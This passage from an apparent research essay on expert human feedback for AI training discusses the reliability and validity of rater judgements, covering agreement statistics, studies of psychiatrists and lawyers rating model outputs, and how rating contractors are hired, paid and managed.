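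The third rater scores much higher than the pharmacist despite rating the most dangerous answer as the safest. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn about the same problem, using the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars but predicts nothing. A high index shows only that a rater applies some standard consistently, though a low one is still a good reason to doubt the rater.

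Tests of the index have had mixed results. In experiments with known answers, its ranking of people agreed moderately with their accuracy (the rank correlation was about 0.5 for students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for golfers putting at a target). But in the first study in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no relationship between pilots' flight experience and their scores, and no significant difference between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students.

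Real specialists can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, people compared pictures of bumblebees in three repeated trials. Experts repeated their answers more often than the others, but they weren't reliably better at repeating correct ones. Across all groups, 27% of decisions were the same wrong answer three times. A developer could use the index to screen out erratic raters, then use a few answers with known faults to identify those who are consistently wrong.

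### Experts and crowd raters on the same answers

If expertise makes a difference, experts and crowd raters should sometimes choose different answers. MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, lets researchers check this. The institute recruited raters through the platform Prolific to compare more than 10,000 pairs of answers, and two ordinary crowd raters and two raters screened for expertise judged every pair (Miranda, 2024, *Hybrid preferences*).

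Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed the votes and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half the pairs had no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner while the other called it a tie.

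Each group was unanimous on these pairs, so they are probably easier than average, and Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. On the full dataset, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. The groups differed about as often when one model was much stronger than the other as when the models were evenly matched.

However, expertise may not explain the split. Jha ran the same test on MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, using verdicts from the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Two groups of knowledgeable people therefore differed about as much as experts and crowd raters did. MultiPref also has no correct answers to show which group was right, and its makers call its specialists "expert crowdworkers", who may have considerably less expertise than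 a practising pharmacist.

Changing the raters did not affect the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because most of the differences averaged out. Jha calculates that a ranking of ten models over the same range would have an 86% chance of at least one change. Averaging may also help a reward model, but the model learns from individual votes, so reversed winners become part of its training data.

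Jha then had three model graders judge a sample of the pairs. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts'.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

One possible explanation is that developers train models largely on crowd preferences, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing the models' training data. The effect is also small compared with the effect of answer order. The graders reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers, and the table covers only pairs where they didn't. When Jha included every pair, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them could have been due to chance. Still, a developer who validates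 a grader against crowd votes shouldn't assume it would agree equally well with specialists.

### How companies find, test and instruct experts

AI developers mostly hire specialists through other companies, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, had lost content marketing work to AI. She came to Mercor by answering a LinkedIn advertisement for writing jobs paying $45 an hour or more. Mercor also approaches people directly. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan reproduces an email inviting him to join a network of "generalist" experts who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output.

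Mercor's main test is an interview with an AI. Contrary Research describes a 20-minute video call in which a voice agent goes through the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions about their field. Candidates can retake it up to three times, and some roles add a written exercise with rubrics. Mercor's staff then review the interview, according to Fortune (2026).

An interview measures how well a candidate talks about a subject, which is close to what Collins and Evans mean by interactional expertise. It can't easily show whether the candidate would notice that a friendly, tidy answer is missing a warning. Having candidates review answers with planted errors, suggested earlier as a test of model-assisted diagnosis, would show this more directly.

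Briefings can be rushed. Katya's Zoom briefing for her second project was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The work was to grade conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Nobody tells workers which developer they are working for, and managers refer only to "the client". This protects trade secrets, but it may also make judgements less accurate. A pharmacist, for example, can't judge how much a chatbot needs to explain without knowing whether it serves patients or doctors.

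Some projects pay only for "stumpers", prompts that the current model fails. Workers told Dzieza that these take time and ingenuity to write, since a model may solve advanced physics problems and then suggest changing trains between two lines that never meet. Stumpers are efficient for finding weaknesses, but they give a distorted picture of everyday use, so the developer also needs ordinary questions.

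### Pay

Advertised pay varies widely, even within one profession. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, tracks job postings and calculates the median hourly rate on each platform. Its 4 December 2026 figures include postings from all countries.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
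| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Location explains only part of the gap. The median across law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some individual offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys, and a February column in Advisor Perspectives is headlined *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The expertise needn't be technical. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with its co-founder.

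An hourly rate alone doesn't show how much people earn. Mercor pays an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report, says the company pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, or about $135 each. If the average rate stayed the same, each person would average only about an hour and a half of paid work a day, though the hours are surely very uneven.

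The rates also show why developers economise on expert judgement. At twelve minutes per comparison, the pace in the PRIMEAPE test set, a medical vote costs $36 at the highest median rate and $7.40 at the lowest, before the platform's charges. The cheaper vote may be just as good, because the rate may reflect where raters live or how badly they need the work. A developer can find out whether it is as good only by testing the raters.

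### Time limits, sudden stops and borrowed answers

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding as they went on, while time limits got shorter and pay fell. On one later project, Katya had to write rubrics as well as prompts that the model would fail on, in the same time as before and for $8 an hour less. Mercor's contractors install a program, Insightful, which records their working time to the second and tracks their activity. Mercor may deduct time the program classes as unproductive. Chris, a screenwriter, switched the program off while he read instructions, and finished long tasks unpaid, because he feared that managers would drop him for being slow.

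Unpaid work like this makes the records misleading. If the records show that a rubric takes two hours when it really takes three, a developer may cut the limit to two. Time pressure probably also makes some faults easier to miss than others. A tired pharmacist will still see a spelling mistake but may well miss an omission. When new tasks appeared on Katya's project, workers rushed to claim them before they ran out. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) quotes another passage from the report, in which a worker waiting for tasks writes, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not."

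Projects can also stop without warning. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. In an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes being hired for and dropped from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give as much notice as possible. These interruptions can make the data inconsistent, because each restart may bring in people who haven't learned how the last group settled difficult cases. The same answer could then get a different score in May than in March, and the reward model would learn from both. Short notice also favours people who are free at any hour over people who work shifts, such as pharmacists.

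The companies forbid raters to use AI, because they are selling human judgement, but some raters use it anyway. Dzieza describes a retail specialist whose time limit for writing a stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder, then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written. Prompts written this way may miss weaknesses that only a person in the trade would think of. If raters also take their criteria from AI, the developer pays expert rates for rubrics with the same gaps as model-written ones, which were large in RubricBench.

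AI assistance isn't necessarily harmful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, human labels improved a reward model most when annotators had search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol. But those researchers knew about the assistance and could measure its effect. A developer who believes that a rubric was written without AI has no reason to check it for a model's mistakes.

### When the model is better than the expert

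Paying experts becomes harder to justify once a model does the task better than they do, as is already the case in translation for some languages. In the 2025 evaluation described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group far more often than human translations did. But human raters produced that ranking, so people could evidently recognise when a translation was better than one written by another person.

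Recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters couldn't see on their own but recognised once somebody led them through the position. Similarly, few people can quickly find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everybody accepts "sky". This suggests that an expert judging a stronger model should ask it to show its reasoning. Doing so may backfire if the reasoning is coherent but wrong, because a coherent story makes people more confident whether or not it is true.

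Even an expert who is usually less accurate than the model can help find its mistakes. Suppose a model gives correct medical advice 90% of the time, a pharmacist judges correctly 80% of the time whether advice is right, and their errors are independent. The pharmacist will disagree with the model on 26 answers in 100. The model is right on 18 of those and the pharmacist on eight, so always siding with the pharmacist would make things worse. But those 26 answers contain eight of the model's ten mistakes, so they are a good place for a second expert to look. The benefit shrinks if the pharmacist and the model tend to miss the same things.

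A model can also be more accurate than the people whose judgements it was trained on. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' standards consistently. A reward model may improve on its raters in the same way, but it can't remove errors that the raters make consistently. If every pharmacist overlooks the diuretic, the reward model's scores won't reflect it either.

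When experts disagree with a machine's ranking, their votes can show whether they know something the ranking leaves out. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts compared pairs of material structures that a numerical score had already ranked. Suppose two experts each vote against the score on 30% of pairs. If these votes were independent mistakes, the two would disagree with each other on 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. If they had the same reason for rejecting the score's choice, they would disagree with each other less often.

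In 44 of the 45 possible pairs, the experts disagreed less often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The average gap was about eight percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for some comparisons being harder than others. They conclude that the experts shared a criterion. That criterion could be real knowledge that the score lacks or a prejudice common to the profession. Votes alone can't show which it is, but a laboratory test of the rejected structures could.

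In mathematics, checking a proof no longer has to depend on the expert's ability. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a mathematician can be sure a proof is valid even if they could never have found it and perhaps can't follow it. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This is much less work than checking a thousand steps, and it mainly requires the ability to state a standard.

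In medicine and law, programs can check only part of an answer. A program can check an answer about painkillers against a database of drug interactions, or confirm that the cases cited in a brief exist. But until the outcome is known, it takes judgement to decide whether the advice suits the patient or the argument will persuade a court, and a lawyer gets only one attempt with a brief.

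## Agreement: how far experts give the same judgement

A developer who trains a model on a pharmacist's verdicts assumes that the pharmacist would give the same verdicts next week and that other pharmacists would mostly agree. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one person judges the same item on different occasions, and inter-rater reliability is how closely different people's judgements of it match. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that researchers have studied agreement most in radiology, because it is easier for several doctors to read one image than to examine one patient. Several experts can judge the same chatbot answer just as easily.

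### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of the same 100 answers.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 82 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

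kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The low kappa makes sense if the developer mainly wants to catch bad answers, because the second grader fails only two of the ten answers that the first grader fails. If each grader had passed half the answers, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged 1,139 answers to legal questions. On faithfulness, pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 74.7%, so a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.379. On correctness, they agreed 94.2% of the time with the same level of chance agreement, and kappa was 0.771.

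Kappa can also seem too low when one verdict dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem becomes noticeable once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases, and that an alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, is less affected. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and for the two graders above it gives 0.80 instead of kappa's 0.11. Because the two statistics can differ this much, it is best to publish the whole table. Geijer and colleagues also warn that kappas from different studies can't be reliably compared.

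Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. Suppose a pharmacist scores three answers for safety, giving 1 to answer A, which recommends the usual ibuprofen dose, 4 to "Ask your pharmacist first. Paracetamol may be safer." and 7 to answer B, which warns about the kidneys. A more generous colleague gives them 3, 6 and 9. The variance between answers is 9 and the variance between raters is 2, so the ICC for absolute agreement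 is 9/11, or 0.82. The ICC for consistency, which ignores constant gaps between raters, is 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a difference between them shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. Here the gap would disappear if the pharmacists compared the answers instead of scoring them, since they put the three in the same order.

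### The same rater three days later

Disagreement between two people is hard to interpret without knowing how often each would disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small test. People recruited through Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on personal details. After three days, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

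The raters preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was slight. With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers then used only strong preferences to test their reward model. The raters did not have to be professionals, but they were the best judges of which answer they would want.

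Two experts who agree on only about 70% of pairs may still have the same standards. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair but votes for it only 80% of the time, because of tiredness or inattention. If the rater votes twice on the same pair, the votes match when both follow the preference or neither does, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Two raters with identical preferences and the same rate of slips would also agree 68% of the time. To find out whether the experts' standards differ, a developer has to ask some of them to judge the same pairs twice.

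### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, measured agreement between specialists in mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models answered each message. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

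| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
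| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Every single-rater ICC was well below 0.40, the level under which a common rule of thumb calls agreement poor. Disagreement was also among the highest on the topics with the highest stakes. The psychiatrists' scores lay on average 0.60 points from their mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was marginally higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations than for those on suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small, at about 0.14 points, but unlikely to be due to chance.

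Much of the disagreement came from one rater scoring consistently lower than another. On boundaries (how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI), psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. A constant gap like this is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never disagreed about which of two answers was better.

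Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and scored generously if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed how much users differ in culture and circumstances. Because the model lacks this information, C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave high marks if the answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

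Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. This seems too pessimistic about boundaries. Almost anybody could check whether an answer "says it comes from an AI" and whether it "suggests professional help". If the rubric had listed these as separate criteria, A and C would probably have agreed on nearly every mark and disagreed only about the weights, and the developer would have known what the dispute was about. Empathy is harder to split into separate criteria.

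With only three raters, the study can't show whether a difference reflects a clinical outlook or one person's habits. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every answer only once, so the study can't separate one-off mistakes from consistent differences in judgement. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so C's high scores on them are hard to interpret. Psychiatry may also be an unusually difficult case. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which psychiatrists' diagnoses had kappas from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the condition. In the studies described earlier, professionals in law, finance and science marked explicit criteria as met or not met, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.91. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

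### Two larger panels

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a far larger group of experts, made up of psychiatrists and psychologists, reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

This looks much better than the psychiatrists' results, but OpenAI gave no figure corrected for chance. If the clinicians called half the answers desirable, 71–77% agreement would mean a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The clinicians also had only two options, while the psychiatrists had five-point scales.

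*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement on a very different task. It describes OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, financial forecasts and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by people, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, and an automatic grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

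These percentages include partial credit. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three options would average 56%. The experts were therefore only about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement, and the automatic grader less than a quarter. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts have an order, but alpha can handle ordered categories.

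Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. So expert comparisons may become less reliable as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful.

### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to use more of them. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

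*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the psychiatrists' pooled scores, this gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which matches the table. To reach 0.75, which counts as excellent under the rule of thumb, a developer would need nine psychiatrists per answer. For boundaries alone, where *r* is 0.087, the developer would need 32.

Majority votes also become more accurate with more raters. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five such raters, that rises to 84%.

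Both calculations assume raters make their mistakes independently. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose each of three raters has only a 30% chance of noticing that ibuprofen is dangerous with the user's two medicines. A majority of them will notice it only 22% of the time, so three raters do worse than one.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) found such a bias in model graders. Four models each scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times, and 15 counselling experts scored the same sessions. The ICC between a model's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the quality it was scoring. Even with the three runs averaged, every model rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and scores that were more consistent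 between runs were not necessarily closer to the experts'.

### Error or differing standards?

Developers who average scores usually treat disagreement as error. Experts get tired, overlook things and read instructions differently, even when the facts aren't in doubt. If disagreement comes from such errors, better instructions should help experts agree more often, and there is good evidence that they can.

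For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad hired experts at $250 an hour to judge models' answers to questions about images, with three experts judging each answer. In early trials, some experts flagged points that the image left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then rewrote the instructions, telling experts to count serious omissions as errors and to concentrate on major, objectively wrong points. The share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so this is a substantial gain. Part of it may have come from making the task easier, since the experts no longer had to rule on doubtful details.

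In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) looked for human votes that no reasonable standard would support. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots. When the principles favoured only one answer, raters still chose the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in a safety dataset from Peking University. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs, so trade-offs between them can't explain most votes. But GPT-4o may have made some of these apparent mistakes, and some raters, who never saw the list of principles, may have applied a sensible standard that wasn't on it.

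The opposing view is that experts who know the same facts can weigh them differently, and averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds. When A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's judgement. C's scores are the best evidence for this view, because C applied one strict rule to hundreds of answers and could explain it, which a careless rater wouldn't do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites similar findings among the public. A study of 1,500 people from 75 countries found that preferences varied with the person and the context, and other research found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

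Similarly, a pharmacist who follows Healthify's stricter advice might disagree with one who follows the NHS's about whether answer B's "ask first" is firm enough, even if neither has missed anything.

Both views are probably right about some disagreements, and developers can partly tell which are which. If a rater votes differently three days later, at least part of the disagreement was noise. If a rater changes their vote after reading a colleague's reason, they had probably overlooked something. If raters still disagree after both checks, they are probably applying different standards. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce conformity instead of better judgement, so it seems safer to have raters exchange written reasons and revise their scores privately than argue until they agree.

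### Training on disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the share of votes instead of the winner. Suppose two of three pharmacists prefer answer B. A majority vote records only that B is better, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. If the vote share of 0.67 is used as a soft label instead, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when B's reward exceeds A's by ln 2, or about 0.7. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such soft labels to train reward models that predict a spread as well as an average.

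An average and a spread still can't show that opinion has split into two camps, as it did between psychiatrists A and C. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore predicts a probability for each possible rating, so it can represent two separate peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested a related approach against individual people's scores and found that the predicted distributions had several peaks more often for examples where people disagreed more.

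Other methods predict how particular people would vote. In Jury Learning, which the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes, a model predicts each rater's verdict from the text, the rater's past labels and demographic information. A developer then chooses a jury and uses its predicted votes. This makes explicit whose standards the developer follows, but predictions are likely to be poor for groups with few raters.

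Once a reward model can predict a split between experts, the developer has to decide how training should respond to it. Suppose one answer would get a 5 from psychiatrists like A and a 1 from psychiatrists like C, while another would get 2.8 from both. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.8, but a method such as MaxMin-RLHF, which favours the worst-served group, would choose the second. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead lowers the reward wherever human annotations vary, so that a model gains less from exploiting doubtful scores. In mental health, where experts disagree a great deal about answers to suicidal users, this discounting might teach a model to prefer bland replies that draw no objections but give little help.

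Jafari and colleagues recommend using strong disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. They also suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits its callers. A general chatbot can't easily do the same, because its next user might be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

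## Validity: which form of judgement tracks quality

Validity is how far a judgement measures the quality that a developer wants to measure. High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee it. Suppose ten crowd raters say which reply to the ibuprofen question is safer, and all ten pick answer A, the friendly one that gives the usual dose. They would probably all pick it again next week, but a user who follows it may injure their kidneys.

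### Finding a standard

A drug reference can show that the ten raters are wrong. Most expert work has no such reference, so comparisons between forms of feedback tend to be circular. Whichever form is used to define the better answer, expert votes or a rubric, will look more accurate than the other.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways around this problem. First, researchers can measure agreement, although the ten raters show what agreement misses. Second, they can use an outside indicator of quality, such as a known correct answer or, in law, which side won the case. But a good brief can lose because the facts are bad, so a method that predicts outcomes well may be tracking the facts of the case instead of the quality of the writing. Third, they can create answers that deliberately differ in quality, then check which method puts them in the intended order.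 This avoids the circularity, provided that the answers actually differ as intended.

### The same argument in schools

Education researchers debated rubrics and comparative judgement before AI researchers did. Supporters of rubrics argue that fixed criteria make marking more consistent and leave a documented basis for every mark, a case for which Yang and colleagues cite Jonsson and Svingby (2007). In 2012 Pollitt made the case for comparative judgement, which turns markers' choices between pairs of work into a scale, much as Thurstone had proposed. Its supporters argue that the quality of an essay doesn't divide neatly into parts, and that experienced markers recognise qualities nobody thought to include in a rubric.

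Later research complicated both positions. Markers who use a rubric often let their overall impression affect the marks for single criteria, so rubric marking is less analytical in practice than intended. In a 2020 study of second-language writing by Sims and others, comparative judgement seemed to work about as well with novices as with experienced markers. That makes it cheaper, but novices and experts may both be responding to features such as length, which research on essay marking has found can bias judgements. Both methods can produce high levels of agreement, so agreement hasn't settled the dispute.

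### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues generated answers of different quality to 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Typical tasks are drafting counterarguments to a brief or listing the steps needed to close a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for each task. The instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, all to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They kept the differences subtle so that comparing the documents wouldn't be too easy. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one 69% of the time.

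Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the documents. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with Harvey's rubric or compared the three possible pairs, but never both. The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
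| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The second row counts tied rubric scores as half right, so random guessing would score 50%. The times don't include writing the rubrics, and including it would widen the gap. Eight model graders also did better at comparing than at applying the rubrics.

### How big is the advantage?

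The rank correlations exaggerate the gap. With only three levels and no ties, a rank correlation can take just four values: 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, −0.5 if one level moves from one end to the other, and −1 for the reverse order. Yang and colleagues also pooled the judgements on each task, about 17 for each pair of levels, before calculating the correlation. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time, but at 54% each, the majority is right only 63% of the time. Pooling thus widens a 13-point gap to 30 points.

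Yang makes the same point in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026). With enough independent raters, the correlation approaches 1 even if each rater is right only 51% of the time. The percentage of single judgements that are correct is therefore the better guide for a developer who plans to train on them.

Length is a more serious problem, because the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers chose the higher-level document only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer one, but length could still have swayed them. To test this, the team had Claude write new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons matched to their earlier ones, and the excellent document's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

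Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%. If length were balanced, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rubric figure also covers comparisons between good and intermediate documents, and length may have raised some rubric scores too.

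Some of the length effect may also be legitimate. A legal memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer, and the rewritten documents may have gained useful analysis. The experiment can't separate a preference for that analysis from a bias towards long documents.

### What the rubrics measured

The rubrics may have done badly because they measured something other than what the researchers varied. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from two levels on a single criterion, both got the same points in about three quarters of cases. In a task about a deposition, for example, the rubric awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript, so a criterion can't separate the three levels if documents at every level mention the phrase. The excellent document beat the intermediate one only slightly more often than it lost (14.1% of cases against 10.5%).

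Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. About 80% matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, usually completeness. The rubrics were therefore a poor way to detect nuance or good judgement, and different rubrics might have worked better.

The "excellent" documents may also have been worse in some respects. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, they earned more points on average than the intermediate documents (10.3 against 9.4), but they lost more in deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material (3.0 against 1.9), so they scored slightly lower overall. If GPT-5.4 was right, the longer documents contained more errors, as did the longer medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to write. However, the human graders' deductions made little difference, so this pattern may be peculiar to GPT-5.4.

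The most senior lawyers' choices are another reason for doubt. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level document in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years chose it in 74.3%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either senior lawyers are less impressed by length, or the levels don't match what they value.

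Two companies with a stake in legal AI and expert data took part in the study, and each has an employee among the authors. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers, and the other 11 came from two large law firms. None of the lawyers had helped write the rubrics, so they may have read some criteria differently from the people who did.

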